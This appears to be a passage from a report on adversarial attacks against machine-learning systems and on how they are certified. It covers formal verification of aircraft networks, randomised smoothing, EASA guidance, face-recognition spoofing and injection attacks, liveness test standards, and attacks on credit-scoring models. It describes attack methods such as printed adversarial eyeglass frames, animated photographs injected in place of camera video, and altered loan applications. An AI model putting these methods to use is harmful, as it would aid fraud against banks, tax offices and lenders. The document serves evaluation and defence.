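The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may get the same advice again even when the intruder is far away. The researchers examined the counterexamples and accepted this behaviour. The property was at fault because it did not allow for this tendency.

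The single refutation in the last row revealed a real error. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or output "clear". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

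Katz and colleagues also tested robustness in the usual sense, by checking whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. They used five arbitrary inputs to one network and let each number in an input change by up to a set limit, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.1. For three of the inputs, no change up to 0.1 altered the advice. For another, Reluplex found an adversarial example at a limit of 0.05 but proved that none existed at 0.025. Larger limits took much longer to check. For one input, the proof took six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

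These proofs cover the network's advice, but they do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the proofs with other methods to check that the aircraft stays clear. A proof also does not help if an attacker falsifies the intruder's reported position. The network then gives the correct advice for the false position, just as a perfect diagnostic model would report a forged tumour.

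### Bound propagation

Most of the best verifiers today start by calculating bounds on each unit's value, which Reluplex used as an aid. These bounds limit how far the value can move when the input varies within its own limits, and the verifier carries them through the network layer by layer. If the bounds on the output exclude a wrong answer, the proof is complete.

A network with two units illustrates how this works. It takes an input x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x) in its two units, and outputs y = a + b. The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1.

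The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows a and b to both be 1 for the same x, which is impossible.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It places a straight line above each unit's bent graph:

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which completes the proof. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true graphs add up over the layers, and the final bound may still be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, as Reluplex does, and computes new bounds for each. In the example, if x is positive, then a equals x and b is zero, so the bounds are exact. This method is called "branch and bound", and graphics processors can work on many branches at once.

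Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these methods have come. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Some of its results were:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
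|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Stated ranges of position, heading and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft bearings | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | For example, 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16, everyday photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 in every value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
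| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | Five limits, from 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the 116-second limit for each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases. These cases appear to test the first property in the earlier table, for which Reluplex had needed more than two and a half hours per proof on average. Part of the gain comes from better hardware.

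Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG16 but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and more than a third of their cases remained unsolved. In most of the traffic-sign cases, no verifier could have proved robustness, because the networks had adversarial examples within the limit.

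Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained with the latest methods for doing this. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, the better of two such networks classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The leading model on RobustBench is far more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images, but its robustness is not guaranteed. A manufacturer that wants a proof at this limit would therefore have to accept a model that misclassifies more than four in ten ordinary images. At a limit of 2/255, accuracy falls less, to 83.5% on ordinary images, and certified accuracy is 66.0%.

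### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. Even so, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner received one. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have found better proofs, but it gave wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed nearly all cases with adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

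Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Verifiers may soon take little work to write, so a regulator could ask for the same proof from several verifiers built by different teams. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; in 2026 there were eleven.

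Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but real computers round them, and two machines may round them differently. If an output lies very close to the boundary between two answers, the network on the aircraft may not behave as proved. Reluplex, the tool built by Katz and colleagues, also rounded its own calculations to save time. They monitored the accumulated error but did not claim that this guaranteed a correct result. An assessor should ask for a safety margin in the property being proved, and for tests on the computer that will run the network in flight.

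### Randomised smoothing

For large image classifiers, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee that does not require anyone to analyse the network's layers. The method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier around an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
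2. Run the existing classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the label that the most copies received.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image has an L2 norm smaller than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed value is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

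The formula holds because a change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with each label cannot change much. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r = R. Cohen and colleagues proved that this guarantee is tight, so nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from pA and pB alone.

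Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one grey level out of 255. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, so the existing classifier has to recognise very noisy images to provide protection against a change that nobody could see. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same radius would allow a change of more than five grey levels per value.

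An attacker may also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. This is outside the certified radius, so the guarantee would not cover even a sticker the size of one pixel.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers every attack within the radius, even by someone who knows all the weights. It applies only to the classifier that takes the vote, so a manufacturer cannot certify this version and then sell the faster original. The vote also requires running the network many times for each image. If 688 noisy copies all received the same label, a tester could be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. The certificate includes the remaining 0.1% chance of error because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*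 (2020) therefore describes the guarantees as probabilistic.

A certified answer can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses smoothing to certify that whole regions around an adversarial example receive the same wrong label. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose label is both correct and certified. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, at a radius of 0.5. For a 224 by 224 image, that radius allows a change of about a third of a grey level per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

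The shape of the certified region is another limitation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian noise with the same strength everywhere gives a guarantee in L2 distance only. Researchers have developed other kinds of noise that protect differently shaped regions, and some have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve. Certified defences against data poisoning give guarantees against limited changes to the training data instead of the input.

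### Real attacks and certified limits

The stickers, patches and forged tumours described in earlier sections fall outside any limit that a verifier can certify for an image classifier. So far, verifiers can handle only very small physical changes to a scene. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. An assessor of a driver-assistance camera would learn almost nothing from a guarantee that covers only such small movements, since the car's vibration moves the camera further.

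Proofs are far more useful for small control networks with few inputs. The inputs to an ACAS Xu network are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state a range that covers every situation of a certain kind, and the verifier can check all of it. The range already includes everything an attacker could do, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how far an attacker might move each value. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, the networks certify the safety of simple control systems with two to six variables, and each property covers the entire bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

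This reply is convincing for networks that receive a few physical measurements, but many aircraft functions would use camera images as input. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of the taxiway. To make the problem small enough to verify, the designers put an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 cases. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and an attacker who paints a false line on the taxiway could cause the camera to capture an image outside that set.

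A manufacturer can sometimes design the system so that only a small part needs a proof. If a camera model estimates the aircraft's position and a separate small network sets the steering, a verifier can check the steering network for every position. The camera model then needs other protection, such as a comparison with satellite navigation, much like the GPS rule that stopped the simulated cars from leaving their lanes.

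### How EASA treats machine learning

For conventional aircraft software, developers show which requirement each piece of code fulfils. They cannot do this for a neural network's weights, which come from training and do not correspond to individual requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has controlled the data, the training and the testing well enough to trust the model on inputs it has not seen.

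EASA's main guidance is a concept paper whose second issue covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works together with a person (Level 2). EASA names learning assurance, explainability and an assessment of ethics as the paper's foundations. The paper is not law, but EASA already applies its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a product with features that existing rules do not cover.

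EASA accepts that formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) can provide part of this evidence. It tested them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, these methods can help to meet some of the paper's key objectives, which include showing that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The project combined them with statistical techniques. The test case was fairly easy, since ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance and no aircraft uses them to steer.

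The bearing networks in VNN-COMP come from the same company and do the same job. Seven tools solved all 62 cases for these networks in 2026, so a manufacturer of a similar product could hardly argue that proofs are impractical. The 17 counterexamples are also useful, because each gives the developer a specific input to examine. It is less clear what the best evidence is for larger models. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance, and has published the project's final report.

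### The 2025 proposal and the industry standard

EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable ways to comply, and explanatory guidance. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and hopes to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later. The notice is the first of two stages, and the public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

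EASA's notice on AI introduces requirements that apply whatever the technology, rather than adapting existing regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists a notice on aerodromes, published on 28 April, as the first of 2026, so EASA had not issued a second AI proposal that year before that date. Until EASA adopts final rules, manufacturers have to agree with the agency on the evidence for each project.

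EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) still called this issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

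Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard that has been in preparation since 2019 by a joint committee of two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The committee took comments on a draft in August and September 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In December 2026 the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives 31 December as the new target. The title has changed from "guidelines" to "considerations", which may mean that the committee expects to prescribe less.

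The same committee is drafting a separate report on information security for AI in aviation, also with a target of 31 December, so deliberate attacks may be covered in a different document from ordinary robustness. A manufacturer could use a proof like those for ACAS Xu for both documents, because the proof holds for every input in the range, whether a faulty sensor or an attacker produced the input.

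## Attacks on face recognition and identity checks

Banks, tax offices and border agencies often confirm a person's identity by comparing their face with a photograph on file or in a passport. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the person if the two lists are similar enough. No official watches an online check, so the software must also decide whether a live person is in front of the camera. Many suppliers already send this software to independent laboratories, which attack it and measure how often they succeed. Neither the UN vehicle rules nor the FDA's guidance sets a comparable numerical limit on successful attacks.

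An attacker can wear a pattern optimised to mislead the network, or show the camera a mask or a recording. They can also get a blended photograph into a passport, or feed the software a video in place of the camera's picture.

### Printed eyeglass frames

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition networks misidentify the wearer (*Accessorize to a Crime*). Their method searched for a single printable pattern that worked in many photographs, as did the later method behind the stop-sign stickers. At each step, their program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. It also penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras record badly. A pair of frames cost about 22 cents to print and covered roughly 6% of the picture.

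Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, and attacked two networks whose weights they knew. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of images. One researcher could not fool one of the networks until he wore larger frames. He was the only person with glasses in that network's training photographs, so the researchers suspect it had learned to associate glasses with him.

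Passing for a particular other person was harder:

| People the network knew | Target | Target was the top match | Target also passed a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | A colleague | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

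The last column is closer to a bank's identity check, which compares the applicant with one named customer and rejects a weak match. By that measure, two of the six attacks never worked and two always did. The researchers chose their targets at random, but a thief with a list of stolen identities could look for the victims who are easiest to imitate.

These networks are a decade old, and the researchers trained both themselves, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes later attacks that apply the same idea with stickers, patterned face masks and three-dimensional designs. One method learns from pictures of real glasses so that its frames look like something a person might buy.

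### Masks, recordings and morphed passports

A person who knows nothing about machine learning can attack a face recognition system by holding a stranger's photograph up to the camera. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards call this a presentation attack. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a report for NIST, quotes the definition, which covers any object or human feature that someone presents to a sensor to interfere with the system's policy. This includes silicone masks, videos played on a tablet, and Sharif's glasses.

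Suppliers use the terms "presentation attack detection" and "liveness detection" for defences against someone showing the camera a mask or a screen. A passive detector looks for traces of the mask or screen in an ordinary picture or video. An active detector requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add hardware, such as an infrared light or a depth sensor.

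A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. If one of them obtains a passport with it, the other may be able to travel on that passport. Liveness detection doesn't stop this at the border, because the traveller is a live person without a mask. The digital signature on the passport's chip doesn't stop it either, because the passport office signed the blended picture. An office can prevent this by taking the photograph itself instead of accepting one from the applicant. NIST evaluates software that detects morphs separately from its tests of masks and recordings.

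### Video in place of the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital image or video of a false face directly to the software, which processes it as the camera's output.

In January 2021, Chinese prosecutors described how a group got past a government face recognition check to commit tax fraud. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-resolution photographs and personal data on the black market. They used an app to animate the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, then used a modified phone to submit the video in place of live camera footage. Passing the check let their shell company issue fake tax invoices. Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

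The details of the method come from an unnamed suspect quoted in a Chinese newspaper. The invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. The lost tax would be only a fraction of that, though many accounts of the case treat the full sum as the loss. The fraud also shows that active detection is weak when every user has to nod and blink, because an attacker can prepare the video in advance. Unpredictable instructions are harder to prepare for, though software that animates a face in real time could follow them.

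The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) summarises a later case in Nanjing that involved far less money. A man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

Deepfakes and injection are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* point out that an attacker can show a deepfake to a real camera, or inject a genuine recording of someone who did not know they were being recorded. A detector that looks only for signs of computer generation would miss the genuine recording.

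Injection also makes possible attacks that would normally fail when a camera captures the image. Sharif and colleagues first tried an attack that could change any pixel of the face in the image file. They fooled the network every time with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel, but considered the attack impractical because printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. An attacker who injects the file avoids that error and has the same control over pixels as someone who tampers with a medical scan.

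### How laboratories count failures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test liveness detection and report the results. The laboratory groups its artefacts into species, which are types made in the same way, such as silicone masks or videos on a tablet. It then measures two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine users.
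- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the detector takes for attackers.

Suppose a laboratory tries 150 masks and 150 video replays, and the detector accepts 6 of the masks and 30 of the replays. The APCER is 4% for masks and 20% for replays. The average over all 300 attacks is 12%, but this understates the risk from an attacker who knows the results and will therefore use a replay. For this reason, the standard has the laboratory report the highest APCER for any attack type, which here is 20%.

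An average is also easy to improve without changing the product. If the laboratory added 700 crude paper printouts and the detector caught them all, the average would fall from 12% to 3.6%, but a fraudster with a video would still succeed one time in five.

A detector gives each picture a score, and its operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A stricter setting catches more masks, which lowers APCER, but it also turns away more genuine customers, which raises BPCER. A supplier that quotes only one of the two rates therefore gives the buyer little information about how well the detector works.

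Both rates measure only the detector. A full identity check also compares the face with a reference photograph, so a mask that gets past the detector may still fail because it doesn't look enough like the victim. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that get past both steps.

### Results from government tests

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still pictures:

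| Attack | Attacks missed, at a BPCER of 1% | Genuine users rejected, at an APCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or tablet | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20.0% |

Different algorithms came first in different rows, so no single one achieved all these figures. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, a bank using even the best algorithm would have to turn away 20% of genuine customers. All the algorithms did worse when the edges of the photograph or tablet were out of view, which suggests they relied partly on seeing the edges or the attacker's hands.

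NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. It kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to those attacks. The tests used stored images, so they did not cover active detection, special sensors or injection. Combining the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation. Many algorithms did better with video than with a still from the same session.

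The US Department of Homeland Security tested complete systems with live volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the first round, in which 660 people took part and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate for screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Active systems rejected 20% of genuine users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. A regulator that sets a limit only on successful attacks could therefore approve a product that locks many older people out of their bank accounts.

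More elaborate attacks worked better against liveness detection. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that ten of twelve combinations of active system and phone met the Department of Homeland Security's limit for Class A attacks, the simplest kind, but only six met it for Classes B and C.

The department ran another round in 2025, with six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems and one passive system kept missed attacks within the department's limit. The passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per check. The other 14 systems exceeded the limit for missed attacks, at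 a time when liveness certificates were already common.

### What a certificate covers

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for passwordless login, certifies products that accredited laboratories have tested. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers remote face checks and the face or fingerprint readers built into devices. For remote face checks, the laboratory uses 15 test subjects and 14 species of artefact, six simpler and eight harder. No more than 7% of attacks with any one species may succeed, and no more than 4% overall. The product in the worked example would fail on the replays alone if the matching step did not stop them. A product that let through 7% of the attacks with every species would also fail, because it would exceed the overall limit. For readers built into devices, the limit is 15% at the lower levels of certification and 7% at the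 higher ones.

Suppliers also often advertise the false accept rate, which FIDO requires them to attest is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This rate measures how often the system confuses two people who are each showing their own face. The FIDO Alliance points out that it does not measure how well the system resists a dedicated attack. Accuracy figures for unaltered road signs and X-rays have a similar limitation.

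FIDO's requirements have become stricter. A draft from January 2018 allowed one simple type of spoof to succeed almost half the time, provided the others succeeded less than 20% of the time. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020 and added deepfake videos to the tests in August 2023. But laboratories show these videos to the camera, and the face programme's listed scope includes matching and presentation attacks but not injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

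A certificate can also remain valid after the attacks used in testing have become outdated. In July 2024, the FIDO Alliance certified an iProov product that had let through none of the laboratory's attacks (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The certificate runs until January 2028. By then, those attacks will be at least three and a half years old, and software for generating video has improved greatly in less time than that.

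There is no good public evidence on how well certified products withstand the newest generated video. The Homeland Security results come closest, but the organisers withheld the systems' names, and the published accounts do not separate certified products from others or give a result for generated video. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that the same iProov product passed an injection test at the "High" level. An outside laboratory ran the test, so the result is better evidence than a marketing claim, but suppliers have no reason to announce the tests they fail.

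### Standards for injected video

That test followed CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in November 2024, according to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The specification explains how to plan an injection test, which includes genuine users so that a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks, which need a separate test, and the evaluation of cryptographic parts such as secure chips.

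A secure chip in the camera could provide the most direct defence against injection attacks. If the camera signed each video as it recorded it, the software could reject any video without a valid signature. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, since many webcams and phone cameras have no such protection. They also warn that injection is easier to repeat on a large scale than a mask attack, which requires a person in front of a camera each time.

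Rules are starting to refer to these tests. The same article reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, already requires suppliers to test for injection and document the results. In the United States, the latest revision of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines added requirements on detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is being developed from the European text. The testing laboratory iBeta expects it in 2027, according to a sponsored post in Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

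Buyers should be careful with level names. iProov's certificate describes "High" as Level 2, while iBeta calls it Level 3 and uses Level 2 for "Substantial", the level below. A buyer who asks only for "Level 2" could get either the "High" or the "Substantial" test.

The European method may stay useful as attacks get easier, because it weights each attack by factors such as the time and expertise it takes. Each level covers all attacks up to a certain weight. When a free app makes a difficult attack easy, the attack's weight falls, and it may move into a lower level. A product that passed at "Substantial" would then face a harder test at the same level next time. This works only if someone keeps the weights up to date and the supplier has to have the product tested again.

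### What other fields could copy

The easiest practice to borrow from ISO/IEC 30107-3 is reporting the failure rate for the worst type of attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests on cars, the average success rate was 6.67%, but two attacks worked on every run against one car's stop-sign function. Under this practice, that function's reported failure rate would be 100%, which would tell buyers and type-approval authorities much more than the average does.

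Naming specific types of attack would also help. The FDA's draft guidance tells manufacturers to consider model evasion, but two manufacturers could do so with completely different tests. If each had to report results for, say, invisible pixel changes, visible patches and forged anatomy, a hospital could compare their products. Accredited laboratories could provide independent testers, so a small manufacturer would not have to hire its own experts.

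Face checks are unusually easy to test against attacks. A mask or printed photograph is cheap to make, a test takes seconds, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Testing a car at 30 mph requires a closed road and many runs in different weather. Road authorities and carmakers would also have to agree on a list of attacks, and it took the biometrics industry years to do that.

The greater danger is that manufacturers build their products to pass tests using the listed attacks. Almost all new attacks got past the language-model defences that were trained on known attacks in this way. NIST keeps the difficult attacks secret, which makes such tuning harder, but secrecy also makes it harder for a supplier to fix a weakness or for another laboratory to check the result.

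A regulator could use a published list for comparison and also give the laboratory a fixed number of days to design an adaptive attack on the product it is testing. The laboratory would then report the best attack it found. Certificates should expire sooner than FIDO's.

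## Credit scoring, false applications and backdoors from suppliers

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and usually comes from a statistical or machine learning model. Lenders use it to approve, price or refuse applications, often without human review. Both the applicant and the company that trained the model may want the score to be wrong in a particular case. The applicant supplies some of the data that the model uses, and the company may have built in a way to get chosen applications approved.

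### What an applicant can change

A credit model takes one row of a table as input, with fields such as income, existing debts and loan size. FGSM and PGD still work in principle, because a neural network has a gradient whether its input is 28 numbers or 150,000 pixel values. But an applicant has much less freedom to change the input than someone editing an image.

Applicants can't change some fields, such as a record of past defaults that the lender gets from a credit bureau. Lenders also calculate some fields themselves, using rules that the applicant doesn't know (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, *TabularBench*).

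Some fields in a credit application have to agree with each other. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month, and pays $1,500 a month on debts, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. If they claim to earn $90,000, the ratio has to fall to 20%. An application that lists the higher income with the old ratio is inconsistent, and a simple rule can stop it before it reaches the model.

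The visibility of a change matters less in a credit application than in an image, because nobody can tell by looking at a plausible income that it is false. The expense and legal risk of making the change matter more. Typing in a false income is free but may lead to prosecution, while paying $2,000 off a card balance costs $2,000. An L-infinity limit ignores this difference. Once the lender has scaled every field from 0 to 1, the limit treats a tenth of the income range and a tenth of the debt range as equally large changes.

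### Attacks on peer-to-peer loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three models on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and then attacked them. About one borrower in five had defaulted. The models were a small neural network, a transformer adapted to tables, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields much like a traditional scorecard.

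The main performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The three models scored between 0.901 and 0.905 on unaltered applications.

The attacker could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of the credit limit in use, the loan's stated purpose and the zip code. AUC fell to 0.74 in a preliminary test in which PGD could alter every field, but stayed around 0.87 when PGD was restricted to these fields. If a lender took card balances from a credit bureau, the applicant could change even fewer fields.

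FGSM and PGD could move each field by up to a tenth of its range. It is hard to say how realistic that is, because the researchers removed implausible values before scaling but don't give the cut-offs. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, and a tenth of that is $870,000. If the researchers had capped income at $250,000, for example, an applicant could have added up to $25,000.

They also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a decision and has no preset limit, and a random attack that sets some fields to their lowest or highest values. For adversarial training, they mixed 20% altered applications into the training data. The table shows what share of the borrowers who later defaulted the transformer flagged:

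| Training data | Unaltered applications | FGSM | DeepFool | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With PGD | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

Even the effect in the first row would be serious for a lender. Each test set held about 62,600 loans, of which roughly 12,300 defaulted. If every future defaulter had used DeepFool, the lender would have approved about 3,100 more of those loans. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because a second set of averages in the same paper gives 60.2% instead of 50.5%.

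The detection rates of around 95% after adversarial training are not evidence of robustness, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing. A model's worst-case detection rate therefore cannot be higher than its rate on unaltered applications. The model trained with FGSM caught 94.4% of defaulters who had altered their applications but only 68.4% of those who had told the truth, so a defaulter who knew this would leave the application unaltered.

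Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Each model also approved the same share of good borrowers with and without these attacks, so the researchers evidently altered only the applications of people who later defaulted. Any trace of tampering therefore marked an applicant as a defaulter. PGD run against the retrained model should not have hurt the attacker so badly either, so the altered test applications were probably designed to fool a different model. If so, the retrained model was tested against old attacks, like those that made so many defences for images look good.

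Training on a mixture of attacks is more promising. The resulting model lost almost no performance on unaltered applications and flagged at least 72.8% of defaulters under every attack tested. The same pattern appeared in a smaller set of loans from another platform, Prosper. Nobody has yet shown how well this model would withstand an attack adapted to it.

### Applications that have to add up

Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't stay fully within the limits on what a real applicant could submit. An attack that raises income without lowering the debt-to-income ratio produces an application that a lender might reject automatically. *TabularBench* enforces such limits. Its credit-scoring data, also from Lending Club, contains 1.2 million applications with 28 fields each, and nine rules relate those fields.

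The benchmark combines two attacks. One is a version of PGD that gets a penalty for breaking the rules and repairs its changes as it goes. The other is a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful applications from each round. Simonetto and colleagues tested five kinds of neural network, with these results on the credit data:

| Network | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: under attack |
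|---|---|---|---|---|
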